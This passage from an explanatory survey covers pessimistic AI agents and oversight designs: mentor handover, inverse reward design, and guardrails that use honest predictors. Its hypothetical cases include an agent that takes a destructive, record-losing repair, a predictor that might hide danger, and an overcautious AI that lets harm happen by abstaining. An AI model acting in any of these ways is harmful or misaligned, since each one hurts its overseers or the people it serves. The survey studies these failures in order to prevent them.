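The overseer no longer needs a complete action model, because the AI considers the possibilities for her. But its collection of world-models must include the true one. Cohen and Hutter suggest a collection that contains every world a computer could simulate, which makes it a mild assumption in theory that the true one is included. With a smaller collection, the AI can miss the same possibilities as the overseer. If none of its models allows for lost records, the destructive method looks good in all of them, and raising β makes no difference.

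A collection that large also makes the calculation impossible in practice. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only when the models are very simple, and they hope that approximations will keep its properties. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a form of pessimism that takes less computation. It penalizes predicted rewards and costs when the agent's model is uncertain. In a simulation of a pole on a moving cart, more pessimism kept the agent within its safety limits and reduced its performance only slightly. The designers had specified those limits in advance, so the test doesn't show whether this kind of pessimism protects against a harm nobody has specified.

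The mentor's own behaviour must be acceptable too. The theorem allows the mentor to cause the event and offers no protection afterwards. Suppose a technician acting as mentor once uses the destructive method, and the reward counts only the working machine. The agent then receives a good reward after the records are gone, which refutes the copy that predicted zero. The agent has learned that the method earns reward and may use it itself. Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to avoid disasters. This is less demanding than having a human stop dangerous actions, which requires recognizing a disaster in the AI's plans. But a mentor who is safe in ordinary work may make mistakes in the strange situations where the agent asks for help.

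Finally, the AI has to be the kind of agent the theorem describes. An overseer can restrict an AI to a permit list without knowing its objective, but she can't make it plan pessimistically by telling it to. The theorem doesn't apply if training has produced an AI that pursues some other aim or weighs only the outcomes it expects.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Cohen and Hutter's agent aims to maximize the reward it receives, but is unsure how the world produces that reward. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the AI is unsure whether the designer wrote the right reward. It treats the written reward as evidence of what she wanted in the situations she had in mind. It assumes she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in those situations that is good by her true standards.

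In their example, a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer never thought of lava, so her tests included none. In those tests, a reward that penalizes lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the robot considers both plausible. It samples possible true rewards and chooses the route with the best worst-case score across the sample.

Suppose the target is worth 1, each square of grass subtracts 0.2, and the way around the lava crosses three squares of grass, for a score of 0.4. The direct route scores 1 plus the value of one square of lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally counts the lava as 0 and drives through it. If the sample includes rewards in which lava is worth −5, 0 and 5, the direct route has a worst-case score of −4, so the cautious robot goes around.

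In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. They did so even when they had no lava detector and only received raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when the designer first ran the readings through a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because it could label lava as a target.

The robot also needs a reference point, because a worst-case comparison depends on where each possible reward puts its zero. If the designers set the scale so that one action always scores zero, the robot will choose that action unless another scores above zero under every reward in the sample. The reference point is therefore a hidden conservative default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Giving the starting position a fixed score makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very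 unsure. In their tests, the average behaviour in the designer's own test environment worked best as the reference point.

Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer didn't consider, but it can mislead the AI when she has overlooked an action. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the AI knows how it would behave under each reward the designer could have chosen. Suppose the destructive repair was already possible in the test environment and the written reward favoured it, but the designer never noticed. Because she chose a reward that leads to lost records, the AI would conclude that she probably doesn't mind losing them. To avoid this mistake, it would need to know which actions she hadn't considered as well as which situations she tested.

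### A simpler pessimistic agent

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar caution without choosing a set of models. The real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a large negative reward, −*L*, is also possible. It maximizes expected value as usual. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose.

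In the three-model example, suppose the third model predicts −*L* for the novel action instead of 0.1. The novel action's average value is then 0.81 − 0.1*L*, which is below the familiar action's 0.7 if *L* is above 1.1. With *L* at 10, the average is −0.19. The mentor takes over whenever the agent's best option is worth −1 or less. With *L* still at 10, this would happen if the third model had a probability of 0.2 and the familiar action were unavailable, because the novel action would then be worth −1.28.

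Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent won't trigger a sufficiently simple event before a mentor does. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that reads the history and stops when the event occurs. Their safety bound is tighter than the 2020 one, which also depended on the environment's complexity. The agent can have several mentors and learns to compete with the best. Over *T* steps, the number of steps on which it falls noticeably short grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3), whereas the 2020 results gave no rate.

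The agent still needs a lot of supervision. To keep learning, it hands control to a mentor at random times, with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, for a period that gets longer as *t* grows. Suppose it looks about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99). Around step one million, it has a 1% chance of starting a handover at each step when it is in control, and each handover lasts about 230 steps. The mentor is then in control about 70% of the time. By step one billion, this falls to about 26%. The share goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but a human mentor would be busy for a very long time.

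### How often an AI must ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object to the Bayesian approach's requirements that the truth is among the AI's models and that the AI can calculate the models' probabilities, so they drop both. In their setting, an AI faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. It aims to get through the whole series without a catastrophe, so small risks add up.

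Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, an AI that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. They also show that the AI can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking ever more rarely, if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. This second result assumes that the AI knows the class in advance. It also assumes that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again, which they call local generalization.

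An overseer has to consider what counts as similar. Wiping a disk may be safe on a test machine and disastrous on a customer's machine that looks almost the same. The assumption holds only if some description of the two situations puts them far apart. The AI also can't discover the better repair, because it never sees how well its actions turn out and learns only from the mentor's choices.

The need to ask for help also limits the pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed as a base policy. With high probability, keeping an AI close to this imitator keeps it at least as close to the trusted humans. But sometimes no action is close enough, and the AI has to ask. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that if the imitator's probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum over all steps is finite. In its first million steps, the imitator would ask at most 10,000 times on average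 if that sum were 1, and at most 100,000 times if it were 1,000.

### Checking the actions of another AI

An overseer who can't build a pessimistic agent could use pessimistic predictions to check an ordinary one. Bengio and Cohen (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the method to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is an upper limit on the true probability. If three members predict 1%, 2% and 60%, the limit is 60%, which would block many harmless actions if the third member's theory is far-fetched. Their bounds therefore also account for each theory's plausibility, but calculating the bounds still requires a good approximation of those plausibilities.

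Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this into a design for a whole system. They would train a predictor to estimate how likely statements are to be true, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail would use the predictor to compare the log-odds of harm from taking an action with the log-odds of harm from abstaining. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the probability of harm is 0.1% when abstaining and 1% when acting, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. A guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block the action and could switch to a safe fallback policy.

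This design doesn't require the AI that proposes actions to be cautious. But the guardrail checks for specific harms, so the overseer needs a list of harms instead of a list of actions, while Cohen and Hutter's agent needs neither. She could have the guardrail check for lost customer records without knowing how the AI might destroy them, but she would have to think of the records.

Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides danger, assuming such predictors are rare and nothing in training favours them. Their guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data. It does not cover harm from honest mistakes, such as those caused by too little data, so an unlisted action could pass if nothing in the data suggests it is dangerous. They also state requirements for some parts of the design without giving an algorithm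 that meets them.

### The costs of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. In the example above, if lava were really worth 5, the direct route would score 6, but the robot would settle for 0.4. A pessimistic AI may also never use the better repair if no technician has used it. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which planning for the worst result in every case did more harm than good. This is one reason to plan for the worst case only among plausible models.

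The AI can still learn about some new options from other people. A mentor can try the better repair first, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that an AI unsure of its reward will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Cohen and Hutter think a pessimistic AI would often outdo a human mentor by using patterns that humans overlook. They tentatively suggest that people "very often" miss patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real, but they have no proof of this for complex environments. Cohen and colleagues later made a more modest claim for the imitator, which they expect to allow performance somewhat above human level but not the best possible.

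A stronger reply is that no AI can get all the benefits of novelty safely. Ebtekar and Cohen point to a proof that an agent guaranteed to find the best policy in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. The overseer therefore has to give up some good surprises, and how many depends on how much harm a bad one would do her. In the three-model example, she loses 0.12 on average by keeping to the familiar action, if the values in the table are also hers. If she would really lose 10 from the bad result, she is better off with the familiar action whenever the probability of that result is above about 1.8%.

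Doing nothing can also cause harm. If a blood bank's cooling system fails in a way that no technician has seen, an AI that does nothing when unsure would let the blood spoil. Cohen and Hutter's agent assesses waiting as it would any other action. If waiting would also bring about an unprecedented event, waiting can have a worst-case value of zero, and the agent asks the mentor. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues also accounts for such cases, because it compares acting with abstaining. If abstaining has a 20% chance of harm and an unfamiliar repair has a 15% chance, the guardrail allows the repair.

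Both replies depend on the fallback of deferring to a mentor. The theory of the pessimistic agent assumes the mentor chooses an action at once, but a technician who takes an hour to answer may be too late to save the blood. Ebtekar and Cohen require a mentor who knows a safe action, and in a new kind of emergency there may be no such person.
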